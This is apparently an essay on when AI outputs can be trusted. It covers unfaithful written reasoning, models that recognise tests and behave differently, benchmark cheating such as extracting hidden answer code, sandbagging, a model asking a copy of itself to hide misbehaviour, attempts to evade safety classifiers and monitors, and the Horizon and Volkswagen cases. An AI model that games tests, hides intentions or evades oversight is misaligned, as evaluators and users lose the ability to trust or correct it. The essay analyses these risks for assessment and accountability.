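|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers found most of the contradictions and invented details, but missed about 60% of the omissions. We can treat a reader's answer as a test result, like the classifier's flags. If she reports an error, the odds that the reasoning is missing a step rather than sound rise by a factor of 39.4/15.5, or about 2.5. If she reports none, they fall by only about 28%, so her approval is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common kind of error.

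When the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that a reader reported an error were about 39% lower than with neutral wording, while trust stayed about the same. Readers who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error.

These participants were not experts, and moral questions don't have answers that anyone can look up. A dermatologist might do much better at spotting a missing step in a diagnosis. But the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error, and a busy doctor may not ask herself this. The study also had no group that saw the verdict without any reasoning, so we can't tell whether reading the reasoning helped.

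### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

A reader who caught every error in a model's written reasoning could still be misled, because the reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it does describe this. One test is to change some of the steps and have the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, it probably did not depend on them. Another test is to measure how strongly a written explanation supports the answer it accompanies. Park and colleagues cite 2024 work that did this and found many explanations that did not fit the model's answers well.

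Anthropic's 2025 study of its language model Claude compared what the model wrote with what it had computed internally. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

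The researchers also gave the model a hard mathematical problem and a hint about the answer. Sometimes it worked backwards from the hint and produced intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. Someone who read only those steps would have thought they supported the answer independently.

This kind of research, called mechanistic interpretability, can provide better evidence than a saliency map because researchers can intervene to test what they think they have found. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in that word. When they suppressed the feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. If the mole company could find the part of its network that responds to ink, it could suppress that part and see how many diagnoses changed. Such tests are close to the experimental justification Duede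 hopes for.

But Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short and simple prompts, and people needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Later methods may be faster and more complete, but finding one mechanism that contributes to an output doesn't show that no other mechanism does. The company might find that its network responds to ragged borders, as it should, and miss the part that responds to ink. To rule out such a part, the company would need a nearly complete account of the network, or more tests.

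Unfaithful reasoning isn't always a problem. Duede says that opacity doesn't affect justification when scientists can verify an output independently, as a mathematician can by checking a model's proof. Faithfulness matters when people treat the reasoning as evidence about the model, for example to predict what it will do with the next case.

Suppose the mole classifier could write "irregular border, several colours" under its output. The doctor could check both claims by looking at the mole, even without knowing whether those features had influenced the output. If the claims were true, they would be reasons to suspect cancer, though she might have noticed them herself. But she uses the classifier partly because it may respond to signs she can't see. For those signs, she would have to know that the written reasons had influenced the output, or else rely on the tests.

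## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

If nobody can explain the classifier's output, the doctor has to rely on the tests. But a passed test is good evidence of reliability only if an unreliable system would probably have failed it. Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge didn't meet this condition, because a broken gauge would also have passed. A test can also be poor evidence if the system behaves differently during testing than in use.

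### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a system is either reliable in use or not. The odds form of Bayes' rule is then

odds of reliability after a pass = odds before × P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable).

If reliable and unreliable systems pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and a pass changes nothing.

Suppose a hospital initially gives a system even odds (1:1) of being reliable, and a reliable system passes the test 95% of the time. If an unreliable system passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the odds of reliability to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%. But if an unreliable system can recognise the test and therefore passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds to only 1.06:1, a probability of about 51%.

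| How often an unreliable system passes | Probability of reliability after a pass | Probability of reliability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

The hospital sees the same result in both rows, so it can't tell from the pass itself which row it is in.

Repeating the test would probably not solve the problem. If each result were independent of the others, the hospital would need 42 passes in the second row to become as confident as one pass makes it in the first. Even that is optimistic, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise the next one of the same kind. Suppose 94% of unreliable systems recognise every test of this kind and pass as often as reliable systems do, while the other 6% recognise none and pass 10% of the time. More tests would soon rule out the 6%, but they could not distinguish the rest from reliable systems, so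 the probability that a system was reliable would stay below 52% no matter how many tests it passed.

The rule of three doesn't help either, since it assumes that software fails as often in tests as it does in use. If a system recognises tests, the company could run 30,000 of them without a failure and still not know how often the system fails in use.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software to get round emissions standards. The accusation covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them.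 In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

The laboratory measurements could be accurate, because the cars did meet the standard in the laboratory. Premise 3 was false because the engine ran differently on the road. A car with this software passes the test as often as one that also meets the standard on the road, so regulators could have repeated the test for years without learning anything about whether the software was there.

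Investigators could still find the deception. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the EPA and the California board uncovered the software after independent analysis. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the EPA then told carmakers it was adding evaluations to look for such software. Anyone who measures a car's exhaust on an ordinary road can compare the result with the laboratory figure. People also wrote the instructions in Volkswagen's software, so an investigator who could read the code could in principle find the lines that switched the controls on and off.

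### How a learned system could do the same

A neural network can behave differently when it is tested without anyone writing code to make it do so. A mole classifier that relies on surgeons' ink marks does better in the company's test than in the clinic, although no one intended this and nothing in the network represents the difference between a test and ordinary use.

A language model could learn something closer to the software Volkswagen's engineers wrote. Suppose its designers reward it for careful behaviour in thousands of training exercises that all look somewhat artificial. The model might learn to be careful in general, or it might learn to be careful when a request looks artificial. Both would earn the same reward, so the designers couldn't tell from the training scores which it had learned. This is underspecification again, but here the feature that matters is whether the situation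 looks like a test.

There is some evidence that language models learn to distinguish tests from use without anyone trying to teach them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined Olmo, a family of models available in versions from several stages of training. They could already find the distinction inside the earliest version, which had only learned to continue text, and it became clearer once the developers had trained the model on example answers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, whose benchmark is described below, cite a finding that, during training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's model o3 began to reason about how it would be graded. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

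### Whether models recognise tests

The word "awareness" in "evaluation awareness" can mislead. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) stress that they use the word loosely and don't mean to compare models with human minds. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that we should distinguish between a model recognising a test, writing that it has recognised one, and acting on that recognition.

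Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were which. The best AUC was 0.83 overall (guessing would give 0.5), and 0.95 for transcripts of a model working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps.

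Li and colleagues updated this work with 746 transcripts and 12 models. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and at each of three large companies the newest model did better than the older ones. But asking every model the same fixed set of questions could lower the AUC by up to 0.08. Models from every company also tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. About 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which model had written them. So a model that seems to recognise a test may partly be responding to a style of writing.

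Asking a model directly gives something like an upper limit, since a model that can't pick out tests when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The other common method is to count how often a model mentions the possibility without being asked. This gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. In a well-known example described by Nolan (2025) in *'I think you're testing me'*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

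The two measures can move in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer model identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5%. But the rate at which it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A researcher who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

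The institute found an even larger gap in Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. When shown real interactions paired with synthetic copies, Opus 5 identified the real ones 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. Yet it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. The institute attributes these low rates mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic.

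Unprompted mentions are rare in other models too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that they stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But in each of six open-weight models, Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers contained one. The researchers derived the signal from pairs of prompts matched in style and content, but the test and real prompts it separated also differed in topic and length, so the signal may partly reflect these differences.

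### Whether models act on it

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in use. Suppose an unreliable system recognises 94% of tests. If it never acts on that recognition, it passes only 10% of the time, and a pass raises the hospital's confidence to 90%. If it behaves as a reliable system would in half of the tests it recognises, a pass raises that confidence to only 66%. If it does so in all of them, the figure is 51%. So measuring recognition alone can't show how much evidence a test result provides.

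The most direct evidence that models act differently when tested comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour reduced the bias in almost all the models given that sentence. This shows that behaviour can depend on whether a situation is labelled a test. But models would normally have to infer that they were being tested, and the added sentence might also have worked as a request to be careful.

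Abdelnabi and Salem avoided such labels by altering the weights of three models to strengthen or weaken the internal signal. Before the change, 17.7% of the responses one model, QwQ-32B, gave to their own set of prompts showed signs of recognising a test. This share rose to 57.9% when they strengthened the signal and fell to 0.8% when they weakened it. They also found that the effect on how often the models carried out harmful requests varied in size and direction.

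Weakening the signal made one model, Qwen3, carry out harmful tasks about twice as often when the requests were realistic. An ordinary safety test could therefore make this model look safer than it is. But strengthening the signal made models more likely to comply with requests that contained obviously invented details, perhaps because nothing suggested that anyone would really be harmed. A test with such details could make a model look more dangerous than it is. So we can't assume that a model looks safer than it is just because it recognises a test.

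Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed its answers only slightly, if at all. They also cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar changes affected how often models took covert actions. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. An edit may also have little effect if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model actually reaches its answer.

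Recognising a test probably matters less for accuracy than for conduct. A model that can't work out a diagnosis still can't when it detects that it is being tested. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) fits this view. When prompts to GPT-OSS-20B were worded like a test and included a request to show its reasoning, its responses grew by more than 1,000 characters, but its accuracy fell by about four percentage points at one setting and rose by about eight at another. However, a model that can follow a rule about patient privacy could still follow it in tests and break it in use.

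There are exceptions. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test, work more carefully when it detects a test, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Still, evaluation awareness matters less to the doctor, who mainly wants to know how accurate her classifier is, than to a company that wants to know whether an AI agent will stay within its permissions when nobody is watching. When the question is about conduct, this awareness can make any conclusion impossible. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

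### Cheating on tests

A system can also pass a test without doing the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

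METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

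| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Which row to use depends on what we want to know. METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a programmer who wants working software, because code that only appears to pass the checks isn't what she asked for. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its abilities. This matters to someone who wants to know how dangerous the model could be.

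Leaving out the attempts is sometimes a fair compromise. Suppose 100 of the mole classifier's 1,850 correct answers came from a diagnosis accidentally printed in the corner of the photograph. Its accuracy would be 92.5% if we counted these answers as correct, 87.5% if we counted them as wrong, and 92.1% if we left them out. The last figure is a good estimate as long as the 100 lesions were neither easier nor harder than the others. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

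METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond its competitors'. Its judgement therefore relied partly on information from the designers. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

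Improper solutions don't always make this much difference. Anthropic found 11 more in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. When it blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could measure the difference because it had identified leaks that it could block. GPT-5.6 Sol made far more attempts at improper solutions, and METR could not determine from its existing data what the model would have done without them.

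### More realistic tests and monitoring in use

If a model recognises tests by their artificial details, testers can remove those details or base their tests on real interactions. The UK AI Security Institute's methods seem to have made models mention tests less often, but Opus 5 could still distinguish the institute's copies from real interactions when asked. Some differences are also hard to remove. A test of whether a model would sabotage important research has to give it an opportunity to do so, and such opportunities are rare in ordinary use. In Anthropic's system card, the institute reports that Opus 5 actively continued an attempt to compromise safety research in 2 of 1,482 runs, but says it can't be confident that this reflects how the model would behave in use.

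OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. The measure would help readers judge how much weight to give a pass, but it would depend on models answering honestly when researchers ask them about tests.

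Ideally, researchers could tell from a model's internals whether it has recognised a test, whatever it writes. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of interpretability methods on a model they had specially trained so that they could check the methods' answers. None reliably detected when the model had recognised a test, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. Better methods may succeed, but a low reading from today's methods is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

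Monitoring a system in use avoids some of these problems because the cases are real. It can also reveal behaviour too rare for most tests to catch. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs. At a rate just below that, a test of 1,000 cases would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten. But monitoring finds problems only after they occur, so it suits uses in which people can stop or reverse the harm.

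A clean monitoring record needs the same scrutiny as a passed test. Suppose a monitor would catch 90% of unsafe systems within a month and never raises a false alarm. A month without an alarm multiplies by 10 the odds that a system is safe. But if half of all unsafe systems had learned to avoid the monitor completely, a clean month would multiply those odds by only 1.8.

METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see. It took this as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring would also have caught more dangerous tendencies. It also gave OpenAI credit for not training the model to change its written reasoning, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if future models show much less misconduct,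 they may be behaving better or may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders can't tell which from ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

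## Who tests, who sees the results and who can check them

According to premise 1, the designers tested the tool thoroughly and it did well. Under premise 5, the user may take their word for this. But test results usually pass from the engineer through managers, sales staff and perhaps a hospital's purchasing department before they reach the doctor who reads the leaflet. Any of these people can leave something out, by mistake or on purpose.

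Suppose the mole company's engineers removed 150 blurred photographs before the test, and the classifier would have got 90 of these right. Its accuracy on all 2,150 photographs would have been 90.2% instead of 92.5%. The difference is small, and the engineers may have had good reasons for removing the photographs. But the doctor, who sometimes takes blurred photographs herself, does not know they were removed.

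### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from its making. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge themselves, because they have seen the failed runs and the judgement calls. It is lowest, forming the trough, among people who are committed to the technology but rely on others for their knowledge of it, such as managers and customers. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to be the most confident in it.

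If MacKenzie is right, a user who judges a tool by its sellers' confidence will tend to trust it too much. She would do better to ask the engineers, but she seldom meets them.

The curve is a sketch based on several pieces of research, so we shouldn't expect it to fit every case. Lahsen, who interviewed climate modellers and observed them at work, found that it was often hard to tell the producers of a model from its users, and that modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. An engineer may be attached to a tool she has spent years building, and its users may have other evidence to compare it with. So asking the designers doesn't guarantee a candid answer, even if nobody intends to mislead.

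### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall, and it prosecuted many of those it suspected of theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

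Fujitsu's support staff kept records of known errors. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could leave a branch's terminals with conflicting records of cash transfers, which created a false shortfall. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that it had been around for years. Another bug could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss it and recorded in their notes that it might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

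The certainty trough explains part of this. Fujitsu's support staff dealt with bugs every week, while many people at the Post Office knew Horizon mainly as a system their organisation called robust. But the 2010 notes show that some Post Office staff also knew about bugs. And people close to the system weren't always candid about it. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had not told the courts about bugs he knew of.

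More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the technical questions in the Horizon Issues judgment. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. He also found that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was far from robust, and that its successor's robustness was questionable at first but much better by the time of the trial. Fujitsu's staff, he found, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

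Horizon could have been right about almost every branch and still have been poor evidence in court. Suppose there are 10,000 branches. In one year, staff steal from 20, and bugs create false shortfalls in another 20. The system is right about 9,980 branches, or 99.8%. But the Post Office investigates only the 40 branches with shortfalls, and in half of those nobody stole anything. The doctor has the same problem with flagged moles, but she can send a mole to a pathologist. A subpostmaster who knew she had not taken the money had no equivalent test to convince anyone else.

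### How the presumption shifted the burden

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output in court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Mason explains in *Evidence from computers* that courts already presumed that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the commission thought this presumption would cover computers too. The Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the commission's consultation.

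The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the resulting presumption as rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. For a subpostmaster, this worked as follows:

1. The Post Office presented Horizon's figures, which showed a shortfall.
2. The court presumed that the computer had been operating correctly.
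3. To challenge this, the subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault that could have affected her accounts.
4. That evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which she often did not know existed.
5. Without it she could not rebut the presumption, so the court accepted the figures.

The prosecution still had to prove its case, but Mason argues that the repeal reversed the burden of proof in practice, because defendants then had to show why a computer's output should not be accepted as true.

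Solicitors Journal reports that the barrister Paul Marshall traces the mistake to two assumptions: that operators can see most computer errors, and that most errors come from what operators type in. If both were true, the presumption would be fairly harmless, because a defendant would usually have noticed the error. A bug that makes accounts appear to balance is a clear counterexample. Mason gives another, in which a man bought a fish supper in Ayrshire but his bank statement showed him at a café in Devon, 450 miles away, and he noticed only because he knew where he had eaten.

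In the division of labour Huang and Grote describe, developers and the authorities that use a system should have to show that it is reliable in general, because they have the records and the expertise. A person affected by one of its decisions has to find an error in that decision. Because of the presumption, the Post Office did not have to show that its system was reliable, but the subpostmaster still had to find an error, and she needed the Post Office's records to do so.

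The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and points out that no change to the presumption that computers work correctly can stop people from misleading a court. This is true, but it doesn't show that the presumption was harmless. The presumption allows someone relying on a system to say nothing about whether it works, when they would otherwise have to produce records that a defence expert could examine.

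The same applies to premise 5. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a tool has a serious fault its engineers know about. A warning has to pass through four people to reach the user, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The warning then reaches her only 41% of the time, so if she hears nothing, she should still think there is a 37% chance of a known fault. If one of the four always suppresses warnings, she should stay at 50%, because she would hear nothing whether or not there was a fault. Goldberg would say that she is entitled to expect a warning, which helps to explain who is to blame but does not make the warning more likely to arrive.

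### Attempts to change the presumption

In May 2022, a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption because it applied widely and could be rebutted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). In 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed the remaining Horizon convictions. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable.

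The main objection to reform is that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay many trials. Section 69 dates from 1984, and the ministry warned that if Parliament restored it unchanged, it might now cover every email and text message. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system. The presumption would still apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records, including photographs, messages and breathalyser readouts.

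The distinction is sensible for text messages but harder to apply to a breathalyser, which calculates alcohol concentration from a sensor's signal. A better reason for exempting breathalysers might be that people understand how they work and can check them against samples of known strength. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, similarly argues that the presumption properly covers only instruments already recognised as generally trustworthy. That would include a thermometer but not a new classifier. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, propose treating evidence generated by software, including AI, as a separate category.

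In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Its explanatory statement, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), says prosecutors would have to offer "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of the hardware and software they relied on. The legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) says AI and deepfakes make the amendment all the more important.

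By March, peers were discussing a narrower plan that would change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, but leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and, according to Parallel Parliament, asked how a defendant could contest an output without proper access to the system that produced it. Another peer responded to the worry about delay by citing a letter from the minister, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires strict authentication. The peer added, Parallel Parliament reports, that criminal courts in these countries had not ground to a halt.

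The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). In September, almost a year and a half after the call for evidence closed, the ministry still promised on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

### The proposed American rule

A committee of the US federal judiciary has proposed a new Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness. Under the proposal, the machine's output must meet the requirements of Rule 702 if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The output must then help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

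| Rule | What the party relying on the output must show |
|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | That the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect accuracy |
| English presumption, since 2000 | Nothing, unless there is evidence of a fault |
| Proposed Rule 707 | That the output meets the reliability standards for expert evidence |

The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The proposal isn't in force and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

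The proposed Rule 707 seems better suited to learned systems than either English rule, because both English rules depend on whether the computer was working properly. We can check this for a thermometer by comparing it with its specification. But a classifier can carry out every multiplication correctly and still label a healthy mole "diseased". Nobody wrote down the rule it should follow, so we have no such specification to compare it with. Rule 707 concerns whether the method is reliable and whether it suits the case, which are close to premises 2 and 3. A defendant would still face a practical difficulty, because the rule's text doesn't give her access to the program or to the designers' test records.

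### What a certifier needs to see

Users who cannot assess a tool themselves could rely on someone other than the designers or the seller. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards while other experts scrutinise their work. They recommend that developers give certifiers a "construction model" containing four things:

- the main elements of the system and how they interact;
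- the crucial design choices;
- the problems the developers expect in particular uses;
- what they have done about those problems so far.

The last two would let people outside the company learn about some of the engineers' doubts. The mole company's construction model might list the blurred photographs, the cameras the company never tried and a suspicion that ink affects the results. It would not explain any output, but a certifier would know what to check first. Schmidt and Blatt accept that a full explanation may be unattainable, but hold that certifiers need some basic information about how a system works to anticipate its errors.

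Developers may not have this information either. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot that uses AI components from many sources, possibly with hundreds of developers. The final builder cannot fully see these developers' work and testing. The builder is also a user of other people's tools and relies on their test results much as the doctor relies on the leaflet.

Schmidt and Blatt also want certifiers to certify the training of the robot's operators. They think trust in certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable without the freedom to expose certifiers' misconduct, so they limit their claim mainly to liberal democracies.

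### How AI companies report their own tests

The companies that build the most capable AI models design many of the tests, run them, and publish the results in documents such as system cards. Outsiders also do some testing, but the companies largely control what those testers can see. For example, when METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared.

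Selective reporting is a risk whenever a company decides which results to publish. In an earlier example, a reliable system passed a test 95% of the time and an unreliable one 10% of the time, so a single pass raised the probability that a system was reliable from 50% to 90%. Suppose the company instead runs ten independent tests and publishes only one passing result. An unreliable system passes at least one of the ten 65% of the time, and a reliable one almost always does, so the published pass raises the probability only to about 61%. Readers who saw all ten results could easily tell the two kinds of system apart, since a reliable system would usually pass nine or ten tests and an unreliable one only one or two.

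In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators working inside a company could in principle see failed tests, discarded versions and engineers' doubts, which outsiders can't get from a system card. How much the public gains depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission. If an evaluator discovers a serious fault but may tell only the company's managers, users have nothing more to rely on.

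On 29 September, both companies and four others signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois legislators have taken up a bill, SB 315, on independent audits of AI developers.

The European Commission has firmer powers than an invited evaluator because it doesn't need a company's goodwill to test its model. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, which Schmidt and Blatt compare to their construction model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source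 code, and has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. But the Commission still needs staff who can design good tests, and these powers don't require it to evaluate every model before release.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Designers' own tests sometimes stop a release. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

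This is some evidence for premise 1, because a company that would release a model whatever the results gives users no reason to treat a release as a good sign. Suppose half of all finished models are unreliable, and a company releases every reliable one. The value of a release then depends on how many unreliable models it holds back:

| Share of unreliable models held back | Probability that a released model is reliable |
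|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

The decision suggests that OpenAI isn't in the first row, but we can't tell from one case which of the other rows it is in. To find out, we would need to know how many other models had similar results and what the company did with them. An embedded evaluator might be able to count these cases.

OpenAI also made the decision while under public scrutiny, because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. Without that scrutiny, it might have decided differently. A rule written before testing, stating which results would block a release, would give outsiders a better reason to expect the same decision next time.

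### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, written by the developer, that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With only a list of test results, readers have to work out for themselves why the results should make them confident. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long asked for safety cases, and some AI companies have begun to write them.

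A safety case can be badly wrong if its writers begin by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

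Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to prevent this, and described it in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020). They use "defeater", a term from epistemology, for any reason to doubt part of the argument. Developers and assessors must actively look for defeaters, record them, and either answer them or show that any left unanswered are too minor to matter. The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Evidence must also distinguish between a claim and its rivals, which Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge did not do.

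Suppose the mole company wants to claim that its classifier will detect at least 85% of diseased lesions in the doctor's clinic. Its case might begin like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier detects about 90% of diseased lesions in the company's test population | 900 of 1,000 test lesions | The company chose this network because of its score on the same photographs |
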